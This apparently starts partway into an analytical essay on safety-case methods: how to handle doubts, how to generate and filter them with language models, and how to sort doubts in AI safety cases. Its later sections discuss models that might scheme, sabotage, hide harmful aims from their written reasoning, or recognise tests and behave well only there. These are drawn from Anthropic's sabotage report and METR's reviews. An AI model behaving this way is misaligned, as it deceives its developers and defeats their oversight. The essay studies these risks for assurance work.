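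six times the team's estimate. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a misjudgement. Forty such doubts could add up to about 24%. So when a doubt seems very unlikely, it is usually more useful to check the reasons for thinking so than to refine the estimate.

The bound also assumes that the team has identified every residual doubt, and a doubt that somebody dismissed as unwarranted adds nothing to the total. Adding doubts is too pessimistic when none could defeat the claim alone. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example with three subclaims held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence. If the parent claim needs all three, adding the doubts (10%, 15% and 20%) gives a confidence of at least 55%. If each subclaim removes the same concerns by an independent route, the parent claim fails only if all three subclaims fail, and confidence is 1 − 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 = 99.7%.

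For this reason the authors no longer recommend adding up doubts as a general way to calculate confidence in a whole argument. They had also noticed that adding doubts, like multiplying confidences, gave a higher figure if someone deleted a branch of the argument, because the doubts in that branch disappeared with its evidence. They argued that the deletion would leave the conclusion unsupported, so the writers would have to repair the argument. Adding is still reasonable for residual doubts that could each defeat the claim.

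### Ways to close a case with doubts unanswered

The main assessment in Assurance 2.0 leaves out accepted doubts, even though small doubts can add up. The rules of Bloomfield and colleagues give the value "false" to any doubt that a team has accepted as a residual risk, as if the team had refuted it. The software then reports the same result for a case with 40 accepted doubts as for a case with none.

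Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that this is odd. They say that they gain confidence that a system has no faults by "ignoring the remaining doubts and defeaters that could possibly expose their existence". They justify this by saying that someone has already judged the risk from these doubts to be insignificant. In 2024 they added that anyone who ignores a doubt on this basis must justify doing so.

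The Nimrod case is a fair test of this justification. Under Assurance 2.0, the open Hazard H73 would have left the top claim unsupported, and nobody could have called the safety case complete, even with its recommendation of "further work". This would have been a real improvement, although an aircraft that is already flying can keep flying with an incomplete safety case unless someone in authority grounds it.

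Assurance 2.0 would have helped less with the later decision to rate H73 "Tolerable". If the Ministry of Defence's project team had entered the hazard as a residual risk, the software would have let the case close. The team would have had to write down why fuel leaks were improbable and what would happen if that was wrong, and an assessor who read the explanation might have asked for the maintenance records. But that protection would have come from the assessor, because the rule that every doubt counts prevents people from overlooking a doubt but doesn't stop them from misjudging it.

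A team can reduce this risk by giving each accepted doubt a number and including it in the assessment, which Bloomfield and Rushby allow as an alternative to ignoring residual doubts. The number represents the team's confidence that the doubt will have no effect, and the team has to explain in writing the doubt's likelihood, the worst harm and how many times it might occur. A case with 40 accepted doubts would then look different from a case with none. But Bloomfield and Rushby leave the choice to the team, and a team with many residual doubts has the least reason to use numbers, because they would make its case look worse.

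Writers can also declare a claim an assumption, which then counts as true under the rules. This is similar to marking a doubt "assumed OK" in eliminative argumentation, except that in Assurance 2.0 writers are expected to justify the assumption. For the system designed to survive two faults, Bloomfield and Rushby would rather record a residual doubt about a third fault than assume it won't happen, because recording the doubt acknowledges the concern more openly.

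One of their examples from 2025 shows how much doubt an assumption can hide. A team uses tests to argue that some software is correct, and assumes that its procedure for judging the test results is also correct. The authors model this with made-up probabilities and find that faulty software would pass the tests 33% of the time, partly because the procedure itself may be wrong. If the team starts testing only when it has high confidence that the software's specification is easy to test against, the figure falls to 13%.

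A user can also stop a doubt from counting by marking it "addressed". The software then treats the doubt and everything below it as a comment. Bloomfield and colleagues intend this for a doubt that was right and led to a repair, and they ask users to add a note about the problem and its solution. But the published rules don't prevent a user from marking a doubt "addressed" before the investigation of it is finished.

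In the light example, the authors suggest marking the doubt as addressed once they have extended the main argument to cover future failures, before anyone has investigated whether the switch or the wiring will fail. This does no harm if the questions about the switch and the wiring move to the new branch, as the authors propose, because they become unsupported claims there and the top claim stays unsupported until someone answers them. But if somebody marks the doubt as addressed and forgets to move the questions, the light is assessed as OK and both questions drop out of the assessment. An assessor can guard against this by asking which change to the argument or the system dealt with each doubt marked "addressed".

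### Challenges in Goal Structuring Notation

Many safety engineers draw their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), in which boxes represent claims and evidence and arrows show how they support one another. Volunteers from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) maintain the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard*. Version 3 (2021) added the dialectic extension, a set of symbols for challenges to an argument. The club's slides, *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021), relate the extension to Haddon-Cave's criticism of bias in safety cases.

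A reviewer draws a dashed arrow from a counter-claim or a piece of counter-evidence to whatever it challenges, which can be any box or an arrow between two boxes. Challenging an arrow suits undercutting doubts, such as the suspicion that the keypad's reviewers were careless. Assurance 2.0 does the same thing by attaching the doubt to the reasoning step. If a challenge succeeds, somebody draws a cross over the box or arrow it defeated. People can also challenge a challenge.

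The two methods differ most in what happens next. GSN has no value like "unsupported" that spreads up the diagram. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the standard treats the spread of defeat as "a matter for expert judgement", and people are expected to redraw the argument at that point. The standard also leaves practitioners to decide how much of the dispute to show in the final version. In one open-source GSN tool, users mark defeated elements themselves, according to the manual's *Dialectic Extension* page.

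If someone challenged the light's three checks in GSN, the dashed arrow would appear on the diagram, but the box for "the light is OK" would look the same. In a diagram of several hundred boxes, a reader who looked mainly at the top could easily miss the challenge. But a complaint about the lampshade couldn't delay the case, because an expert would see that it made no difference. GSN therefore suits a team with good reviewers who have time to read everything. Assurance 2.0 gives more protection when readers are busy or a project is short of time, but it requires more work on trivial doubts.

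### Weak support as a reason for doubt

In both methods, nothing happens until somebody raises a doubt. Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, propose a different rule in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*. A claim at the bottom of an argument counts as true or false only if there is strong knowledge behind it. Otherwise it is *uncertain*, even if nobody has objected to it.

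Knowledge is strong if it passes four tests:

- **Direction.** There is enough representative evidence, it consistently points one way, and the team has actively looked for evidence on the other side.
- **Interpretation.** The meaning of the evidence isn't controversial, and the team has tried to uncover biases and hidden assumptions.
- **Source.** The people who produced the evidence are trustworthy and have no conflict of interest, or a trusted outsider has verified it.
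- **Method.** They used a recognised method correctly, or independent experts have approved a new one.

The first of these would have caught some of the weak answers in earlier methods. For example, a manufacturer that says "there are no reports of tampering" would have to show that it had looked for tampering.

A team may still treat a weakly supported claim as an assumption if it has a reliable way to make the claim true, or to notice when the claim becomes false and respond. If the matter is beyond the team's control, it can reasonably demand that somebody else take responsibility for it. This test is better than asking whether an assumption seems plausible, because it gives the team a way to limit the damage if the assumption is wrong.

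The authors' example is a machine-learning tool that looks for cracks in photographs of a structure. The main claim is that it detects cracks as well as experts who inspect the structure up close. Tests show that the tool finds about as many cracks as experts do when both use the same images, and the authors treat this knowledge as strong. One doubt is that experts might find more cracks in person than in photographs. The authors don't have strong knowledge either way, so both the doubt and the main claim are uncertain. The argument also depends on the photographs covering at least as much of the structure as a close inspection would, which the authors are willing to assume because they can check and control it.

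The table compares the three approaches.

| Situation | Assurance 2.0 | GSN | Hafver and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has objected, but the evidence is weak | The software presumes that the step is good | No change | The claim is uncertain |
| Someone raises a doubt and nobody investigates | The claim and those above it become unsupported | The challenge appears on the diagram | The doubt is uncertain, and so are the claims that depend on it |
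| Someone confirms the doubt | The affected claim stays unsupported until a repair or acceptance | Someone crosses out what it defeats | The result depends on where the doubt enters the argument |
| The doubt seems too small to matter | The team can accept it with a justification | Experts decide | The claim stays uncertain unless there is strong knowledge or control |

Hafver and colleagues believe that nobody should accept an argument in which any uncertainty remains. They consider a version with probabilities that would show which uncertainties matter most, but warn against it because the numbers would look more precise than the knowledge behind them. Without a way to rank uncertainties, though, a team with 30 uncertain claims has no guidance on where to start. A demand for strong knowledge about everything might also be impossible to meet for a new kind of system with little data and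 no established method.

The proposal also doesn't solve the problem of many small doubts. Suppose a team has strong knowledge that each of 40 doubts has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true. It could reasonably mark each one "false", and the main claim would then be "true", even though the chance that at least one doubt is true could be as high as 4%. Any method with only three values has this limitation, so a team that uses one needs to keep a separate count of the doubts it considers very unlikely but hasn't ruled out.

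Neither approach has much of a track record yet. Hafver and colleagues haven't tested theirs on real cases. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the best ways to find, examine and manage defeaters need further evaluation.

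## Doubts generated and sorted by language models, 2023 to 2026

Under Assurance 2.0, a single uninvestigated doubt leaves a safety case's main claim unsupported. This is manageable when people have to think of every doubt themselves, but a large language model can write a hundred doubts in minutes. In 2023, *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI* proposed that engineers use such models to find doubts they had overlooked, and several groups soon tested the idea.

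When doubts are easy to generate, sorting them takes more work than generating them. At the CERN team's rate of about 0.9 working days per doubt, 500 doubts from a model would take one person 450 working days, or about two years. Even a ten-minute first look at each would take 83 hours. A team will want a quick way to discard most of them, and may want a model to do this too.

A model may be good at producing doubts but bad at sorting them. Researchers have measured whether experts accept a model's doubts as relevant and, less thoroughly, whether the model finds relevant doubts that people missed. None of the studies described here tests whether a model can rank doubts by importance, which is what a team with 500 doubts most needs.

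### Early tests against lists that people had written

*CoDefeater* (2024), by some of the researchers who later designed defeater cards, tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on two safety cases, one for CERN's machine protection system and one about a drone's battery. According to Graydon and Lehman's *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), the CERN test had the model raise doubts about 58 statements, and human assessors judged whether its answers matched an existing list of doubts completely, partly or not at all. The model fully identified more than half of the listed doubts. *CoDefeater* also reports that it produced five new doubts and some far-fetched ones.

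In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2024) at York University in Toronto first tested OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo with 22 questions about eliminative argumentation, such as what kinds of defeater it uses. Two specialists rated the answers 1.40 on average, on a scale from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect). Graydon and Lehman object to this kind of test because the answers are in online manuals. A model that scores well can describe the notation but could still be poor at finding faults in a real argument.

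In the group's next study, *Using GPT-4 Turbo To Automatically Identify Defeaters In Assurance Cases*, Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues gave the same model a harder task. They used nine fragments of safety cases, eight from CERN's and one from the air traffic control example. People had already listed 20 doubts about these fragments, 16 rebutting, two undermining and two undercutting. In the prompt, the researchers explained the notation and the three kinds of defeater, then told the model to go through the argument one element at a time and decide whether anything could defeat each. Some versions of the prompt included a worked example, in which a light turns on unless the bulb is defective, and some included background on the system.

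The researchers measured how closely the model's wording resembled the original list. Two assessors also rated how reasonable it would have been for each doubt to be on that list, from 1 (totally reasonable) to 5 (unreasonable).

| What the prompt added | Similarity of wording (1 is identical) | Assessors' average rating (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.57 | 4.72 |
| An example | 0.56 | 2.94 |
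| Background on the system | 0.39 | 4.00 |
| Both | 0.49 | 3.89 |

In Khakzad Shahandashti's *Examining the Effectiveness of Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Identification of Defeaters* (2024), even the best prompt produced doubts that were only moderately reasonable on average. Adding background information to a prompt that already had an example made the results worse. This is odd, since a human reviewer would want to know as much as possible about the system, but Khakzad Shahandashti suggests that the background may have been badly structured.

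The first two rows also show that similar wording is a poor substitute for judgement. Their similarity scores are almost equal, but the assessors found one set of doubts far more reasonable than the other. The study's measure of "semantic" similarity doesn't solve this problem, because it counts shared words. It would give a low score to "the magnet loses its power supply" and "a cut cable stops the electricity", although an engineer might treat them as the same doubt.

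GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo are several generations old, so these scores are a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026. The scoring problems would affect a test of any model.

### Correct doubts that count as errors

Testing a model against an expert list assumes that the list is complete. Suppose experts have listed ten doubts about a drug pump and a model proposes twelve, six of which match. The model appears to be right half the time (6 of 12) and to find 60% of the valid doubts (6 of 10).

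An engineer then looks at the six that didn't match and finds that three are valid doubts the experts had missed. So 9 of the model's 12 doubts were valid, or 75%. There are now 13 known valid doubts, of which the model found nine and the experts ten. Under the original scoring, the model's three most useful answers counted as mistakes. York's "reasonable" rating was meant to give credit for such answers, but it depends on the assessors recognising a good doubt they hadn't thought of.

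Scores can also be too high if the answers were in the model's training data. This may have happened with GPT-4 Turbo, because CERN's safety case was published in 2023 and the model's training data ran into that year. The York researchers rewrote the fragments in a different format to reduce this risk, but a model trained on the original could still have retained its content.

Graydon and Lehman, who work at NASA, found 14 works on using language models for safety cases, six of which proposed using them to generate doubts. Only eight of the 14 described a test of how well the method worked. They conclude that there was no evidence that the models' ability extends to full safety arguments in any field. They point out that many published "defeaters" are ordinary failures, such as a loss of power, which a normal safety analysis should find. Much of the York list fits this description, including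 the doubt that a magnet loses its connection to the power supply.

They suggest comparing a model with other cheap aids, such as a checklist of common doubts. If engineers using a checklist found as many doubts, the model would add little except more doubts to sort.

### Doubts that engineers chose to keep

Later work examined what a model adds when engineers are also looking for doubts. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) summarises two tests of GPT-4. In one, reviewers assessed 171 doubts about CERN's system and a car's adaptive cruise control. The model had to state what was wrong, where in the argument, and why it mattered. About 52% of the doubts gave concrete information on all three points, and about 5% were too irrelevant or incoherent to repair.

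In the other test, eight practitioners used the model while they developed safety cases. They added about 32% of its doubts to their cases. About 30% of the doubts were found only by the model, and about 23% only by the practitioners. This is the best evidence here that a model can find relevant doubts that people miss, and that people still find some the model misses. But an engineer may add a minor doubt to a case because it is worth recording, so the 32% doesn't measure how many of the doubts were important.

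The practitioners found the model especially useful as a check after they had made a first pass themselves. This order also prevents the model's list from influencing theirs.

Viger argues that a model's fabrications are less dangerous here than in other safety work, because a false doubt makes engineers too cautious rather than overconfident. That is reasonable for one doubt. With hundreds, engineers spend time on false doubts that they could have spent on true ones, and a reviewer who has just rejected twenty silly doubts may reject the next one too quickly.

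Robin Bloomfield, who helped design Assurance 2.0, calls this problem "swamping". In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, Bloomfield (2025) compared the doubts that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini Pro raised about claims from Hardens, a project on digital protection systems for nuclear reactors. Both models identified similar main risks, such as unsound tools and faulty compilers. Gemini's output covered the safety case itself and the system's surroundings more fully.

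Neither model produced the doubt that Bloomfield considered most important, though they found the general class it belonged to. This was one expert's informal comparison, and another expert might have chosen a different doubt. But it shows that a long and sensible list can lack the item a specialist cares about most. Bloomfield also found the search for more doubts "somewhat addictive" and warned that it could displace actual thinking.

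### A program that rates doubts

In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026), Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner tried to automate the review of the GPT-4 doubts from Viger's study. Two people had rated each doubt's statement of what was wrong and its explanation of why, using 0 for missing or unusable, 1 for generic, and 2 for specific and reasonable. The researchers used BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to turn each doubt into a list of numbers. They trained a classifier mainly on doubts that the two raters had scored the same, then tested it on 92 that the raters had scored differently.

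The researchers report an average score of 0.84 out of 1, but this seems to count a rating as correct if it matches either person's. If one person gave a doubt 1 and the other gave it 2, both answers are correct. The published figures imply that at least one person gave a 2 to the explanation for 88 of the 92 doubts, so a program that always answered 2 would match at least one person's rating 96% of the time. Compared with one person at a time, the classifier they judged best overall scored between 0.43 and 0.69.

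The classifier gave a rating of 2 to 86 of the 92 explanations, whereas the two human raters each gave it to 56. A team that used the classifier to discard weak explanations would remove only six.

Rohlinger and colleagues see the low agreement between reviewers as a reason to automate the task. A program would certainly be more consistent, but it can repeat the same mistakes. When two reviewers disagree, their ratings can't establish which of them the program should have followed.

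The ratings also concern how well someone has expressed a doubt. The trivial complaint about the pump's volume keys could get full marks because it names a specific fault and explains it. Some of the program's inputs measure how closely a doubt's wording resembles the safety case. A doubt about something the case never mentions might therefore look less relevant, even though reviewers hope to find such omissions.

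Testing how well a program ranks doubts would require doubts whose importance is already known. Researchers could take a finished system, find the doubts that had led its engineers to change the design, and mix them with several hundred generated by a language model. They could then count how many of the important doubts the program placed in its top 50. Some teams already record a severity for each doubt, as in an example in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026). But severity ratings are judgements, and a program that reproduced them could repeat their mistakes.

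### How often a good filter loses something important

Suppose, for illustration, that a model writes 500 doubts and five of them matter. A filter keeps each of these five with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that it keeps all five is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77,

so the chance that it loses at least one is about 23%. With 20 important doubts, the chance would be about 64%. To bring it down to 5% for five doubts, the filter would have to keep each one with a probability of 0.99.

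A filter can always achieve a high figure by discarding almost nothing, so a team also needs to know how much work the filter saves. If this one keeps 100 doubts and discards 400, it saves about 67 hours at ten minutes per doubt. Whether that is worth a 23% risk depends on what the five doubts are about and how many of them a tired person would have missed while reading all 500.

The assumption that the filter loses each doubt independently also matters. If all five doubts concern one subject that the filter handles badly, it may keep or lose them together. The team would then have a 5% chance of losing all five and would otherwise lose none. The average number lost is 0.25 in both cases, but losing all five together would probably be worse, because a single surviving doubt might have led someone to the other four.

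### Random checks of the discarded doubts

Random checks of dismissed doubts can also test a filter. If none of 100 sampled doubts matters, the true share could still be above zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the share *p* at which a sample this clean would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3%.

In a pile of 400 doubts, 3% is 12. The formula assumes that the pile is much larger than the sample, but here the sample is a quarter of the pile, and an exact calculation lowers the bound to 10.

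That is still twice the number of important doubts in the whole example, so a clean sample is almost no evidence of whether the filter lost one of them. If it lost exactly one, a sample of 100 from 400 has a 25% chance of including it. To have a 95% chance, the team would need to check 380, which would undo nearly all the work the filter saved.

Sampling is much better at exposing a bad filter. If 20 of the 400 discarded doubts mattered, a sample of 100 would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. The team would then know not to trust the filter and could recheck the discarded doubts.

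The team could get more from the same effort by checking every discarded doubt that would mean a death if it were true, and sampling only the rest. It could also plant doubts that it knows to be important and see whether the filter keeps them. To show with 95% confidence that the filter keeps at least 99% of similar doubts, the team would have to plant 299 and see it keep them all. This result might not apply to less obvious doubts, because the ones people think of planting may be the obvious ones.

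These figures assume that the people checking the sample recognise every important doubt in it. If they recognise only 70%, the 3% bound rises to about 4%, or 17 doubts in the pile.

An auditor can check the dismissals only if the team has kept the discarded doubts. Gohar and colleagues want the record of a doubt to include the background of each person or program that contributed to it. An auditor could use that information to sample more heavily from the dismissals that no person had looked at.

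### When one model writes, challenges and sorts the case

A company that uses a model to find doubts may also use it to write the safety case and to sort the doubts. Suppose that a model writes the case for the drug pump and wrongly assumes that the nurses in the trial were typical. When asked for doubts, it may overlook that assumption again. If a person questions the assumption, the model may classify the doubt as far-fetched. The case would then appear to have passed three checks, even though the same mistake undermined all of them.

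Using different models helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. The correlation was substantially higher between accurate models, and between models with the same developer or basic design. Bloomfield warns that shared training data make the doubts from two models less independent than they look.

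This matters for a method Bloomfield tried for estimating how many doubts exist. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging one catch, releasing it, and counting the tagged fish in a second catch. For doubts, the estimate is the product of the lengths of two lists, divided by the number of doubts that appear on both. Bloomfield estimated about 70 doubts from lists of about 40, but called the exercise speculative.

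If there are 100 doubts and two models each find 40 independently, about 16 will be on both lists, and the estimated total is 40 × 40 ÷ 16 = 100. If similar training doubles the overlap to 32, the estimate falls to 50, which makes the lists look more complete than they are.

Shared errors also affect sorting. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared specialised "decision models" with general language models at marking work against set criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when set to high effort and given instructions meant to prevent a known weakness. The pattern persisted with each supplier's more capable version. Some of these apparent errors may reflect disagreement among the human raters, and none of the tasks involved safety cases. Still, the results give teams reason not to assume that a second model will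 catch what the first one missed.

Suppose the team in the filter example adds a second filter, which also keeps 95% of important doubts, and discards a doubt only if both filters reject it.

| How the two filters' mistakes are related | Chance of losing at least one of five important doubts |
|---|---|
| Unrelated | 1% |
| Half of each filter's mistakes have a shared cause | 12% |
| Identical | 23% |

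A single filter that kept 99% of important doubts would have a 5% chance of losing one, so it would do better than two filters that each kept 95% and shared half their mistakes. A team that can afford a much better model should therefore probably use it, even if other models share its remaining mistakes.

A person is a more promising second check if they have information the model lacks. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), which tested language models as reviewers of safety cases, still found a need for human reviewers. Someone who has watched nurses use the pump may know that the trial group was unusually experienced, which a model could not learn from the safety case. But if that person sees only the 100 doubts the model kept, the model may already have discarded the question about the nurses.

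## Sorting doubts in safety cases for advanced AI, 2024 to 2026

AI developers have to sort doubts about their own models, often as a release date approaches. In 2025 Barrett and colleagues proposed an order in which to investigate them. Anthropic has since published several reports on the risks from its models, and outside reviews of those reports show what happened to some real doubts.

### Which doubt to investigate first

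Barrett and colleagues take their example from a template by Goemans and colleagues for arguing that an AI system won't help people carry out cyberattacks. For new kinds of attack, which nobody can test for in advance, the template's claim is that the developer would need at most seven days to detect the attack and take the system offline: one day for detection, five for revising the safety case and one for the shutdown.

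They consider two doubts about this claim. The *detection doubt* is that new kinds of attack have sometimes gone unnoticed for many weeks. The *shutdown doubt* is that managers under pressure to keep a system online have not always followed the shutdown procedure.

A team using the method starts with doubts about reasoning steps, because the argument may be invalid if one of these is wrong. It then takes the doubts that would force the widest changes to the system or the argument, since such changes could waste any work already done on smaller ones. Each remaining doubt gets a score:

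score = (probability + impact) ÷ effort.

Probability is the chance that the doubt will prove right. Impact is how much refuting it would raise confidence in the main claim. Effort is the team's own rating of the work involved, on a scale from 0 to 1. A team can give the three terms different weights.

To estimate the impact, the team calculates its confidence in the claim with and without the doubt. In the example, confidence in the seven-day claim is the product of seven invented figures, two for each of the three stages and one for the step that combines them:

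(0.6 × 0.8) × (0.9 × 0.9) × (0.8 × 0.7) × 0.8 ≈ 0.17.

Refuting the detection doubt would raise the first figure from 0.6 to 0.85 and the result to 0.25. Refuting the shutdown doubt would raise one of the shutdown figures from 0.8 to 0.9 and the result to 0.20.

| | Detection doubt | Shutdown doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that it is right | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Impact of refuting it | 0.08 | 0.03 |
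| Effort | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Score | 1.38 | 0.85 |

The team would therefore investigate the detection doubt first, which seems sensible, although impact has almost no effect on the ranking. If refuting the detection doubt made no difference to confidence, its score would still be 0.75 ÷ 0.6 = 1.25. Barrett and colleagues notice that the probabilities are about ten times as large as the impacts, and advise teams to try different weights. Multiplying probability by impact would be simpler, because a doubt that made no difference would score zero.

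The formula also has no term for harm, so two doubts with the same three figures get the same score even if one concerns stolen passwords and the other a failure of the electricity grid.

### When the order becomes a filter

Barrett and colleagues follow Assurance 2.0, so a team must still resolve or formally accept every doubt, whatever its score. But suppose a team has twelve doubts that take five working days each, and the release is 40 working days away. The team will finish eight and, unless it delays the release, either leave the other four unexamined or accept them because of the deadline, not because anyone judged them small.

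Those four will tend to be the doubts that look unlikely and are hard to investigate. Barrett and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to simulate a panel of 50 experts and estimate how likely each of eight doubts about the cyberattack template was to be right. Seven of the estimates were between 62% and 73%. The lowest, 19%, was for the doubt that a model might scheme (covertly work against its developer) and so undermine the training used to bring out its abilities for testing.

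If this doubt had the same impact as the detection doubt and took as much effort as the shutdown doubt, it would score (0.19 + 0.08) ÷ 0.8 ≈ 0.34 and come last of the three. But it may be the most serious of the eight, because much of the case relies on those tests. The method might still prioritize it at the earlier stage, since a scheming model would probably need extensive changes. It would be more dependable to reserve some of the time, say ten of the 40 days, for the doubts with the gravest consequences, whatever their scores.

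### Why the three tests are harder to apply

Little evidence supports the 19% figure. Barrett and colleagues tested their simulated panel on 100 forecasting questions with known answers and found its probabilities better calibrated than those from the forecasting site Metaculus, but nobody has a comparable set of answered questions about scheming. Repeated runs of the panel gave similar figures, but this shows only that the method is consistent.

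A pump manufacturer can look up how often keypads have confused nurses, but a new AI model has hardly any history to consult. Reassuring test results may also fail to show whether a doubt about hidden misbehaviour is **credible** or far-fetched. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, calls its early results on sabotage encouraging but warns that its method might miss a sophisticated model that misbehaves only when confident of success.

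The relevance of a doubt depends on how models work, which is in dispute. In a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 model, Anthropic (2025) argued that the model couldn't carry out a complex harmful plan without giving itself away, often in its written reasoning. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, replied that a simple harmful aim might never appear in that reasoning. A doubt about unstated aims therefore hardly affects the case if Anthropic is right, but weakens much of the evidence for the model's good behavior if METR is right.

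Some disputes about relevance come from non-technical assumptions. Anthropic's report counts leaks of the company's secrets as a route to catastrophe, on the stated assumption that the company's success makes AI less dangerous overall. A reader who believes the opposite would dismiss doubts about leaks as irrelevant.

Filtering doubts by consequence is difficult because a large enough loss makes almost any probability matter. If a check is worth making whenever it costs less than the expected loss, then a £5,000 check against a £10 billion loss is worth making when the probability of that loss is above 1 in 2 million. Nobody has evidence about a new model that could distinguish 1 in 2 million from 1 in 20 million, so an assessor can rarely dismiss such a doubt as too unlikely.

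### Whether speculative doubts could block every system

The opposing worry is that if severe harms make tiny probabilities count, anyone who can imagine a catastrophe can hold up any system. Assurance 2.0's rule that every raised doubt counts seems to make this easy, and demanding high confidence has a similar effect. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 95% confidence in the seven-day claim, which is only a small part of the full safety case, would require each of its seven figures to be about 99.3%. They think this would be extremely difficult to achieve.

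A team can openly accept a speculative doubt, but doing so requires a risk assessment, which is hard to do convincingly for unknown hazards. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience, meaning the ability to limit the damage from whatever goes wrong. One such precaution can cover many speculative doubts, so the team doesn't have to estimate each one. Resilience helps much less if the harm is immediate and permanent.

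Anthropic's pilot report takes another approach. It examines nine routes by which sabotage could lead to catastrophe, such as corrupting the training data of future models. Anthropic doesn't claim that the list is complete, but it does claim that the same evidence and precautions would largely deal with any other severe route. An objector then has to describe a route that this evidence and these precautions wouldn't cover. That is fair because it requires a mechanism rather than a probability that nobody has, and Boisjoly could have supplied one on the night before the Challenger launch.

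A developer can also make a weaker claim than a safety case does. In the announcement *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain that they avoided the term "safety case" because they were only estimating the risk, not arguing that it was below a level set in advance. With this approach, a new doubt raises the estimate instead of invalidating the whole case. The drawback is that without a limit, a doubt can never be large enough to stop a release.

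The worry is most convincing if the only choices are to ignore a doubt or ban the system. Usually there are cheaper responses than a ban, and the cost rule can be used to choose between them. With a possible loss of £10 billion, a 1 in 100,000 chance justifies spending up to £100,000 on a precaution that would prevent the loss, but not a delay that costs £50 million.

### What happened to METR's doubts about the pilot report

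Anthropic concluded that the risk of Opus 4 contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was very low but not negligible. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low. It had read the unredacted report and internal documents and asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions.

The review graded its objections by their effect on the conclusion. A *minor* issue was very unlikely to change the conclusion, a *significant* one created real uncertainty about a supporting claim, and a *critical* one would probably change the conclusion. An earlier version had 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version has 9 minor, 3 significant and no critical issues, but some of these are new, so the totals don't show how many of the original issues Anthropic resolved.

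| METR's doubt | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Training may have discouraged the model from revealing harmful reasoning | Anthropic corrected its first answer and revised the report |
| The public can't see why Anthropic ruled out a large jump in ability over earlier models | Partly answered: the public report describes the evidence that METR saw, without the figures |
| The model may have harmful aims that it doesn't state in its reasoning | Open, significant |
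| The model may recognise tests, which would make its good behaviour in them less informative | Open, significant |
| Anthropic doesn't explain how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or corrupting training data | Open, significant |
| It is unclear which evidence the conclusion depends on most | Open, minor |
| Being easy to trick with malicious prompts says little about a model's ability to do complex tasks | Open, minor |

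The doubt about training is the clearest example of what an outside reviewer can add. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. The company had been mistaken about a fact in its own records, much as the Nimrod team had been about fuel leaks.

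Anthropic itself also accepted some doubts. It said that leaks of secret information were the route it could least rule out, but also the one furthest from direct catastrophe. It narrowed its claim by excluding two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, partly because they were better at recognising tests.

METR was willing to leave the doubts about unstated aims and test recognition open largely because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had caused no disaster. The argument from limited abilities weakens as models improve. Anthropic prepared for this by listing findings that would call the report into question, including a new model whose reasoning has improved by at least three months' worth of progress at the early 2025 rate, and a study showing that a dangerous model could pass its checks. These are good conditions for reopening a doubt because people can tell when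 they have been met.

Such a report goes out of date quickly. Anthropic had released both of the excluded models before it finished the report. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025), the analysis took six months and required information from hundreds of people. Bowman and colleagues thought more time could have settled some of their disagreements with the reviewers, but chose to publish without waiting.

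### What "very low" meant

Anthropic attached no number to "very low" or "negligible" because, it said, it didn't understand the routes to catastrophe well enough to agree on a precise probability. Readers therefore can't tell whether it meant something like 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 1 million, and many people would accept only the second for a catastrophe. METR's grades have the same weakness, because whether a doubt would change the conclusion depends on what the conclusion means.

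In a February 2026 report, Anthropic rated as very low the risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR pointed out that this answer could mean anything from 0% to 50% and recommended adding an option for less than 1%.

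Five of the 16 participants first gave a higher answer. Anthropic asked those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of them had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but warned that people may feel pushed towards reassuring answers in a conversation. Anthropic didn't follow up in the same way with the people who had given reassuring answers, so any misunderstandings behind those answers would have stayed in the results.

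METR (2026) said in its summary of the original version of this review that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported that the model was automating an important field of research. The doubts about the survey were therefore correct, even though METR thought the claim was true. A developer that treated METR's agreement as resolving those doubts could repeat the same weak survey on a more capable model.

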